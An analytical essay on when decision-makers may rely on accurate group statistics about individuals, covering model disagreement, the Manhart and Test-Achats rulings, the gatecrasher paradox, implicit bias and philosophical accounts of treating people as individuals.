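Organisations that use statistical models to make many predictions often find that equally accurate models give the same person very different probabilities. In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, Roth and Tolbert (2025) imagine a hospital that offers home visits from nurses to the patients most likely to need readmission. If the hospital has two such models, its choice between them decides which patients get a nurse. Roth and Tolbert show that the hospital can avoid an arbitrary choice by using outcomes for the patients on whom the models disagree to correct both models.

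Suppose a firm has records of 400 people it hired, 100 for each combination of training scheme and whether they had a technical certificate. One model forecasts from the scheme alone and another from the certificate alone.

| Group | People | Capable | Scheme model | Certificate model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheme B, certificate | 100 | 80 | 60% | 60% |
| Scheme B, no certificate | 100 | 40 | 60% | 30% |
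| Scheme A, certificate | 100 | 40 | 30% | 60% |
| Scheme A, no certificate | 100 | 20 | 30% | 30% |

Both models are calibrated, and both have an average squared error of 0.225. Neither is better overall, but their forecasts differ by 30 percentage points for half the people.

The firm should look first at scheme B's graduates without a certificate, for whom the scheme model gives the higher forecast. The scheme model forecasts 60% and the certificate model 30%, so at least one of them must be wrong by 15 points or more, whatever share of these people is capable. The actual share is 40%, so the scheme model is 20 points too high and the certificate model 10 points too low, and the firm can change both forecasts to 40%. It can then do the same for scheme A's graduates with a certificate, for whom the certificate model gives the higher forecast. After both corrections, each model's error falls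 to 0.2125.

The firm has to check these two groups separately. Each model's average forecast across the 200 people on whom the models disagree is 45%, so the models would seem to agree if the groups were combined.

After the corrections, the two models agree on everyone's forecast, but some forecasts are still wrong. Both models give scheme B's graduates with a certificate a 60% chance of being capable, but 80% of them are. The models never disagreed about these people, so comparing them could not reveal the mistake. A calibration check now reveals it, because these are the only people still forecast at 60%. Correcting their forecast to 80%, and the forecast for scheme A's graduates without a certificate from 30% to 20%, reduces the error to 0.20.

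The method works for any two models. Each correction reduces the squared error of at least one of them, and since the error can't fall below zero, the corrections must eventually stop. By then the two models give nearly the same probability for almost everyone. Roth and Tolbert calculate that about 34,000 records are enough to bring two fairly accurate models within 5 points of each other for 95% of people. By the same formula, about 3,000 would bring them within 10 points for 90% of people. Both figures are rough because they leave out constant factors. The number of records needed doesn't depend on how many facts each one contains. But the records must come from the same population as the people the models will be used on, so records of staff can't be used to check models meant for applicants.

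None of this helps much with a single prediction. Suppose the firm has one vacancy and an applicant from scheme B without a certificate. If it has records of 100 similar people, it should use their rate of 40%. But this is still a group's rate, and a third model, based on her work history, might give a different figure. If the firm has no such records, only her own outcome could help it choose between the forecasts. That outcome will come after the firm has made its decision, and will favour one forecast over the other by a ratio of at most 2. Even a hospital with 34,000 records can't promise a particular patient a figure that the models agree on, because the patient may be among the 5% for whom their forecasts still differ.

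## When law or fairness excludes accurate group information

A court may forbid people to act on a group rate even when the rate is accurate and remains informative after everyone has looked as closely as possible at the individual. If a direct observation of the individual makes the group rate uninformative, accuracy and fairness lead to the same decision. They can conflict when no such observation exists, as with pensions, where nobody can observe how long an employee will live until long after the contributions are due.

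### Pensions and insurance

The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power calculated from mortality tables and its own experience that its female employees would live a few years longer on average than its male employees, and so draw more monthly pension payments. It therefore took 14.84% more from a woman's pay for the pension fund than from a comparable man's. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court held that this violated Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate against "any individual" in pay because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

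The majority accepted that women live longer on average, but held that an employer may not turn someone down because of a generalisation that doesn't fit her, even if it is true of her group. If a job requires height, an employer can't refuse a tall woman because most women are too short. Similarly, many of the women in Los Angeles would die sooner than the average man, and they would have taken home less pay while working without getting anything extra in retirement. If women live three years longer on average, and ages at death follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of nine years for each sex, 37% of women die younger than the average man.

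The Department replied that equal contributions would make men subsidise women. The Court agreed that they would, to some extent, but pointed out that every insurance scheme involves subsidies, such as healthy members subsidising the medical costs of less healthy ones. The subsidy here would also be small for each man, because there were five men for every woman. If men and women earned the same, a single rate that raised the same total would increase a man's contributions by about 2.5% and cut a woman's by about 11%.

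The Department also argued that it had based the charge on longevity, not sex. The Court rejected this because sex was the only fact about an employee used to calculate the 14.84%. It added that actuaries could unquestionably find differences in life expectancy between races too.

Chief Justice Burger dissented, joined by Justice Rehnquist. Burger agreed that an employer can't keep women out of heavy labour because most women are less strong, since any particular woman can prove the generalisation wrong about herself. But no employee can do that with a life expectancy, and when a pension plan can't be fitted to the individual, Burger thought the employer should be free to use reliable statistics. He was right about accuracy, because sex did improve the estimate for each employee and the Department had nothing better for those it knew only by sex. But his argument seems to justify separate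 contributions by race as well, if the tables were accurate, and he gave no reason for treating race and sex differently.

The ruling was narrower than its reasoning. The Court refused to make the Department repay the women, partly because similar claims could devastate other pension funds, which covered fifty million Americans. It also said that an employer could set aside equal sums for everyone and let each retiree buy the largest pension available for that money. Insurers could still use their mortality tables, so a woman might then get a smaller monthly payment than a man, which Burger found anomalous. The Court had in effect barred the employer from using group rates but still let insurers use them.

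The European Union went further. Its main ruling is the European Court of Justice's *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres* (2011), usually known as Test-Achats after the Belgian consumer organisation that brought the case. A 2004 EU directive required insurers to offer men and women the same premiums and benefits. According to a summary by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, Article 5(2) let member states permit differences if accurate data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Belgium used this exemption in a law that Test-Achats and two individuals asked the Belgian constitutional court to annul.

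The European judges did not dispute the actuarial data. They reasoned that the directive already treated men and women as comparable for insurance, so an exemption with no time limit conflicted with the directive's purpose and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. They declared Article 5(2) invalid from 21 December 2012, which gave insurers nearly two years to adjust. After that date, insurers could no longer charge men and women different premiums for new policies. The European Commission issued guidelines for insurers (European Sources Online), and the Belgian constitutional court went on to rule on the Belgian law (EU Law in Charts Project, 2012).

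A single premium for men and women lowers what women pay where long life is expensive for the insurer, but raises it where men are the worse risk, as young men are in car insurance. Insurers can avoid some of the subsidy by measuring what causes the risk. If men had more accidents only because they drove further, sex would add no information once mileage was known, and a premium based on mileage would be accurate while charging men and women the same for the same distance. If men also drove less carefully, mileage would explain only part of the difference in risk, and women would pay for some of the rest. People can also buy less insurance when a single premium is a bad bargain for them, which raises the average cost of insuring those who stay. This was less of a threat to the Los Angeles fund, since employees can't easily leave a pension plan without leaving the job.

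### The gatecrasher

Courts also resist treating group rates as proof of what someone did. In 1977 the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 people in the seats, only 499 of whom had paid. No tickets were issued, and nobody can say who climbed over the fence. The organisers sue one spectator, A, for the admission money. In a civil case, the side bringing the claim must show that the claim is more likely true than not, and the probability that A didn't pay is 50.1%. Yet it seemed "manifestly unjust" to Cohen that A should lose.

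A higher probability doesn't remove the reluctance. Bolinger's *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations* describes a version in which only 25 of 500 spectators paid, so A is 95% likely to be a gatecrasher. In a related case, a bus injures someone in a town where one company runs 90% of the buses and paints them blue. Most people would not hold that company liable on this figure alone. But if two companies ran equal numbers of buses, they would accept the word of a witness who says the bus was blue and is right 80% of the time, even though this evidence gives a lower probability.

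One reason for the reluctance is that the argument against A applies to every spectator. Kotsoglou (2022) points out in *The Specific Evidence Rule* that the organisers could use it to win against all 1,000, although they know that 499 paid. At $1 each, they would collect $1,000 for a loss of $501. This is a good objection to holding 1,000 trials, but it doesn't explain what is wrong with the first one. A court could also avoid the excess by making each spectator pay 50.1 cents, in proportion to the probability.

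Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1986 that evidence against a defendant must be causally connected to what the defendant did. When a witness reports a blue bus, the colour of the bus caused the report, but A's behaviour hardly affected the number of people who paid. Thomson admitted that it was hard to say why courts should require such a connection, and Krauss, in *Against the Alleged Insufficiency of Statistical Evidence*, argues that nobody has given a good reason. Liu and Liang (2020), in *What it means to respect individuality*, add that the account fails for misleading evidence. If the defendant is innocent, there is no guilty act to connect the evidence to, so even a sincere eyewitness's mistaken report would not count as individual evidence.

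David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher discussed a different explanation in 2012, based on whether the court's belief is *sensitive*, meaning that the court would not hold it if it were false. In Bolinger's version, if A had paid, 26 of the 500 spectators would have paid, and the court would still think A was almost certainly a gatecrasher. By contrast, an eyewitness who reported seeing A on the fence would probably not have done so if A had walked through the gate.

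In Liu and Liang's counterexample, a businessman called Austin calls his daughter "sweetie" in Chinese through a headset. A flower seller thinks he is talking to the woman standing next to him and takes them for a couple. The seller's evidence is about Austin in particular, but the seller holds the belief even though it is false. Cohen's original figures cause a separate problem. If A had paid, exactly 500 of the 1,000 spectators would have paid, the probability that A didn't pay would be 50%, and the organisers would lose. The belief that A didn't pay is therefore sensitive, by a margin of one spectator, but this doesn't seem to make a judgment against A any fairer. Krauss's main objection is that sensitivity matters for *knowledge*, while a civil jury only has to decide what is more likely than not.

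Enoch and colleagues also gave a more practical reason for refusing the statistics. If the organisers could recover the price from everyone in the seats, a spectator who had paid at the gate would have paid $2 in total and a gatecrasher only $1, so the rule would reward climbing the fence. This argument relies on spectators knowing how courts decide, and Krauss leaves such reasons aside because weighing them would take evidence about how people behave. Refusing the statistics also creates a bad incentive, since gatecrashers then never pay, but it gives the organisers a reason to issue tickets, which would show who had paid at little cost.

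The incentive argument fits court practice better than the other two arguments do. Krauss lists many civil cases that American courts have let statistics decide, and in most of them nobody could have kept the equivalent of a ticket. People who fall ill near a toxic dump can rarely prove that the dump caused their own illness, so they rely on the higher rate of disease in the area. Patients harmed by a generic drug may not know which company made their pills, and courts have held each manufacturer liable in proportion to its market share. If these courts had insisted on individual evidence, the companies would have had little reason to be careful.

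DNA evidence is harder to fit in, because appeal courts in the United States have accepted convictions that relied on a DNA match alone, although such a match is also statistical. Enoch and Fisher distinguish it by the reasoning involved. The court infers that the suspect left the sample because that best explains the match, rather than inferring guilt from the suspect's membership in a group with a high crime rate.

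Kotsoglou thinks the demand for specific evidence about the individual reflects a political choice to respect personal autonomy, and that neither logic nor statistics can settle that choice. In an American case, a judge estimated how much heroin a smuggler called Shonubi had carried on earlier trips, partly from the amounts other smugglers had carried. The appeal court demanded "specific evidence" about Shonubi himself. The trial judge complied but complained that the rule had no legal basis. If Kotsoglou is right, anyone defending the rule should say what it protects and admit that it will make some verdicts less accurate.

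### What a mistake costs

Outside court, people use group rates without anyone checking. Gendler (2011), in *On the epistemic costs of implicit bias*, describes a dinner that the historian John Hope Franklin gave at the Cosmos Club in Washington in 1995, the night before he received the Presidential Medal of Freedom. A woman handed him her coat check and ordered him to fetch her coat. Franklin had been the club's first black member and was still one of very few, while nearly all of its many attendants were black. Her guess that he was an attendant therefore took the group rate into account, as textbooks on reasoning advise.

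Gendler argues that people who reject their society's racial categories must either avoid learning accurate facts about how jobs or crimes are distributed between groups, which makes some of their judgements worse, or learn these facts and use mental effort to control the resulting associations. Gendler's "sad conclusion" is that it seems impossible in such a society "to be both rational and equitable". Puddifoot (2019) describes the same apparent conflict between ethical aims and accurate judgement. *Implicit racial bias and epistemic pessimism* (2017) replies that people can learn the facts and avoid both problems by changing their surroundings so that the associations stay inactive.

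The Cosmos Club is a weaker example of the dilemma than it looks, because the woman could have been both accurate and courteous by looking at Franklin's clothes. All the attendants wore uniforms, and he did not. Suppose the building had thirty black attendants for every black member, so that a black man there was 97% likely to be an attendant. If attendants were out of uniform as much as 1% of the time, and members always were, Franklin's lack of a uniform would lower the odds from 30:1 to 30:100, and he would be only 23% likely to be an attendant.

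Some other statistics that people cite against individuals are also much less informative than they seem. Bolinger (2019), in *Demographic statistics in defensive decisions*, considers a woman who sees a man walking behind her at night and wonders whether he is about to attack. Men committed about 80% of violent crimes in the United States in 2015. But even if each crime had a different perpetrator, only about 0.6% of men committed one that year, and far fewer were about to do so at any given moment. If she has already considered how the man is walking, what he is wearing and where they are, adding the statistic may also count the same evidence twice. Bolinger compares this to a fleet of nine safe minivans and one motorcycle. Once you can see that a vehicle is the motorcycle, you learn nothing more about its safety from the fleet's good record.

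But in some cases there is no uniform to look at and the rate really is high. For these, Bolinger separates how probable a claim is from whether someone may *accept* it, meaning take it for granted and stop considering the alternative. People have to accept many things without being certain, such as that the shop will be open. Bolinger holds that they may do so if the remaining doubt makes no difference to what they should do. How much evidence they need therefore depends partly on how bad a mistake would be.

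In an invented version of the Cosmos Club with no uniforms, a guest is 95% sure that a man is an attendant. Handing him her ticket saves her an effort worth 1 if she is right, but insults a member, a harm worth 50, if she is wrong. The expected value is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 50, or −1.55, so she should ask someone at the desk, although she would hand him the ticket if she were certain. She would therefore need to be more than 98% sure to accept that he is an attendant. Bolinger adds that errors based on race or sex build up. These features are visible everywhere, so the same people suffer the same mistake in shops, hotels and offices, which makes each mistake worse than it would be alone.

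On this account the guest can go on believing that the probability is 95%. Babic and Johnson King (2019), in *Moral Obligation and Epistemic Risk*, argue that how bad an error would be may also affect the probability you assign. In their example, a study of 500 women employed by universities finds that 30% are faculty and 70% are administrative assistants. You then meet Mary, who is about to start work at your local university. Babic and Johnson King deny that you must put her chance of being faculty at 30%.

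Bayes' rule needs a starting point. A person's opinion before reading the study can be treated as a count of women she has already met. Someone who thinks it much worse to underrate Mary than to overrate her may start as if she had met 300 faculty and 100 assistants. The study adds 150 faculty and 350 assistants, which makes 450 of each, so she puts the chance that Mary is faculty at 50%. Someone who starts as if she had met one of each ends at about 30%. Both follow the rules of probability, but Babic and Johnson King argue that neither starting point is neutral, because treating the two errors as equally bad is also a moral position.

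They accept that enough evidence should overcome the reluctance, and that not every starting point is reasonable. If the study had covered 5,000 women with the same result, the first person would put Mary's chance at 33%. They also think that refusing to ever assume a woman is an assistant can itself be insulting, because it implies that something is wrong with the job.

This proposal seems to me less convincing than Bolinger's. The reluctant person has not met those 400 women, and if the study is right, only 30% of the women she gives a 50% chance of being faculty will turn out to be faculty, so her forecasts are miscalibrated. Babic and Johnson King could answer that she cares more about one kind of error, but she can act on that concern without changing the forecast, by putting the chance that Mary is faculty at 30% and asking what her job is.

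### Treating someone as an individual

Many people would object to being judged by a group rate, even if a mistake would do little harm, because it fails to treat them as individuals. The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen proposed that treating someone as an individual means using all the relevant information that is reasonably available. This is close to Carnap's rule of total evidence, and it allows the use of a group rate as long as any other such information is used too.

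Benjamin Eidelson gave a more demanding account in 2015. Liu and Liang summarise it as a duty to respect people as agents who shape their own lives, and so to give reasonable weight to evidence of the choices they have made. An employer who ignores what a candidate has done and looks only at the average for her sex fails in this duty. Liu and Liang object that some group memberships, such as religion, can reflect choices as much as actions do. The account also can't explain what is wrong with judging people by features they never chose, such as assuming that a man has a certain kind of face because he is Asian.

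In 2003 the legal scholar Frederick Schauer doubted that any evidence is purely individual. Schauer called what looks like an individual assessment "simply an aggregate of stereotypes". A good work test result counts in a candidate's favour only because people with such results have usually been good at the job. A witness's word counts because witnesses are usually right. On this view, a scheme's record and a test result are both generalisations, though one is often more informative than the other. Bayes' rule treats them the same way.

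Liu and Liang reply that individual and group evidence differ in why the generalisation holds. On their account, evidence is individual if its link to the trait depends on something one can reasonably believe is true of this person. A medical test, for example, works through a process in the patient's own body. By contrast, if 90% of the Buddhists in some population have a disease, being a Buddhist may have nothing to do with why any one of them is ill. They argue that people should normally give individual evidence priority.

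Their example of a basketball trial shows how this priority can reduce accuracy. Lin shoots better than the other applicants in a trial that is 90% reliable, but 90% of the applicants from Lin's school have not been good enough. Liu and Liang think the coaches should rely mainly on the trial. If good shooters pass it 90% of the time and others 10%, Lin's odds start at 1:9 and the trial multiplies them by 9, so Lin is 50% likely to be good enough. Coaches who ignored the school's record would be right far less often than they expected. Liu and Liang say that their view is compatible with Bayesian methods, which can give a vague starting point little weight, but the school's record here is not vague. Their rule is better understood as a moral one that reduces accuracy. A second trial would make the loss smaller, since a second independent pass would raise Lin's probability of being good enough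 to 90%.

They also treat relying on the group as more acceptable when individual evidence is hard to get or little depends on the result. During a deadly epidemic, doctors may give everyone a vaccine that causes severe discomfort to the few people who are already immune, because more people would die if the doctors tested everyone first. If the vaccine would kill immune people, the doctors would have a much stronger reason to test. Hinsch, in *Differences That Make a Difference*, likewise treats the fairness of statistical profiling as a matter of degree, and thinks that profiling is not wrong in itself.

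Schauer seems right that no sharp line separates evidence about a person from evidence about her group, at least as far as probability goes. But the two still differ in practice, because a candidate can do better on a work test by getting better at the work, while she can't change her school's past results. People judged by their own performance therefore have a reason to improve it.

### The choices open to a decision-maker

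The simplest choice is to ignore the group, and sometimes the law requires it. The loss depends on how good the other evidence is. In the example of the two training schemes, an employer lost nothing by ignoring the schemes when it used the strong test, but lost half its profit when it used the weak one. The group can also still affect decisions after it is left out. A firm that deletes applicants' sex from its files may still score them on hobbies or career breaks, which differ between men and women. Such facts are fair to use if they predict job performance in their own right, which the firm can check by comparing people of the same sex.

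Collecting better evidence about the person reduces the conflict, because the group rate then adds less information. This takes money and the candidate's time, and the employer may pass up good applicants while it decides. It is also impossible for some questions, such as which of the Los Angeles Department's employees would live to ninety.

An employer can also use group membership only to decide who gets a further check. The check can be a burden, though this use seems milder than rejecting people because of their group. The table starts with 1,000 graduates of each scheme and uses the strong test. As before, hiring a capable person gains the employer 1 and hiring anyone else loses 1, not counting the cost of testing.

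| Who takes a second test | Second tests | Capable people hired | Others hired | Profit | Chance of a job if capable, scheme A | Chance of a job if capable, scheme B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 810 | 110 | 700 | 90% | 90% |
| Scheme A's passers | 340 | 783 | 47 | 736 | 81% | 90% |
| Everyone who passed | 920 | 729 | 11 | 718 | 81% | 81% |

Retesting only scheme A's passers earns the most, and is worth doing if a test costs less than about a tenth of what the firm gains from a capable employee. But 27 capable graduates of scheme A lose a job they would have got had they trained elsewhere. Retesting every passer treats equally capable people alike, but it requires 580 more tests and earns less, partly because it turns away 54 capable graduates of scheme B to avoid hiring 36 who are not capable.

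If the groups were men and women, an American employer who gave the second test only to women would face the objection that defeated the Los Angeles Department, since each woman would meet a harder standard because of her sex. Even where the law allows such a test, the burden grows if other firms do the same, because a capable graduate of scheme A then has to take a second test at every firm. An employer can limit this burden by paying people for the second test and by ending the practice when scheme A's record improves.
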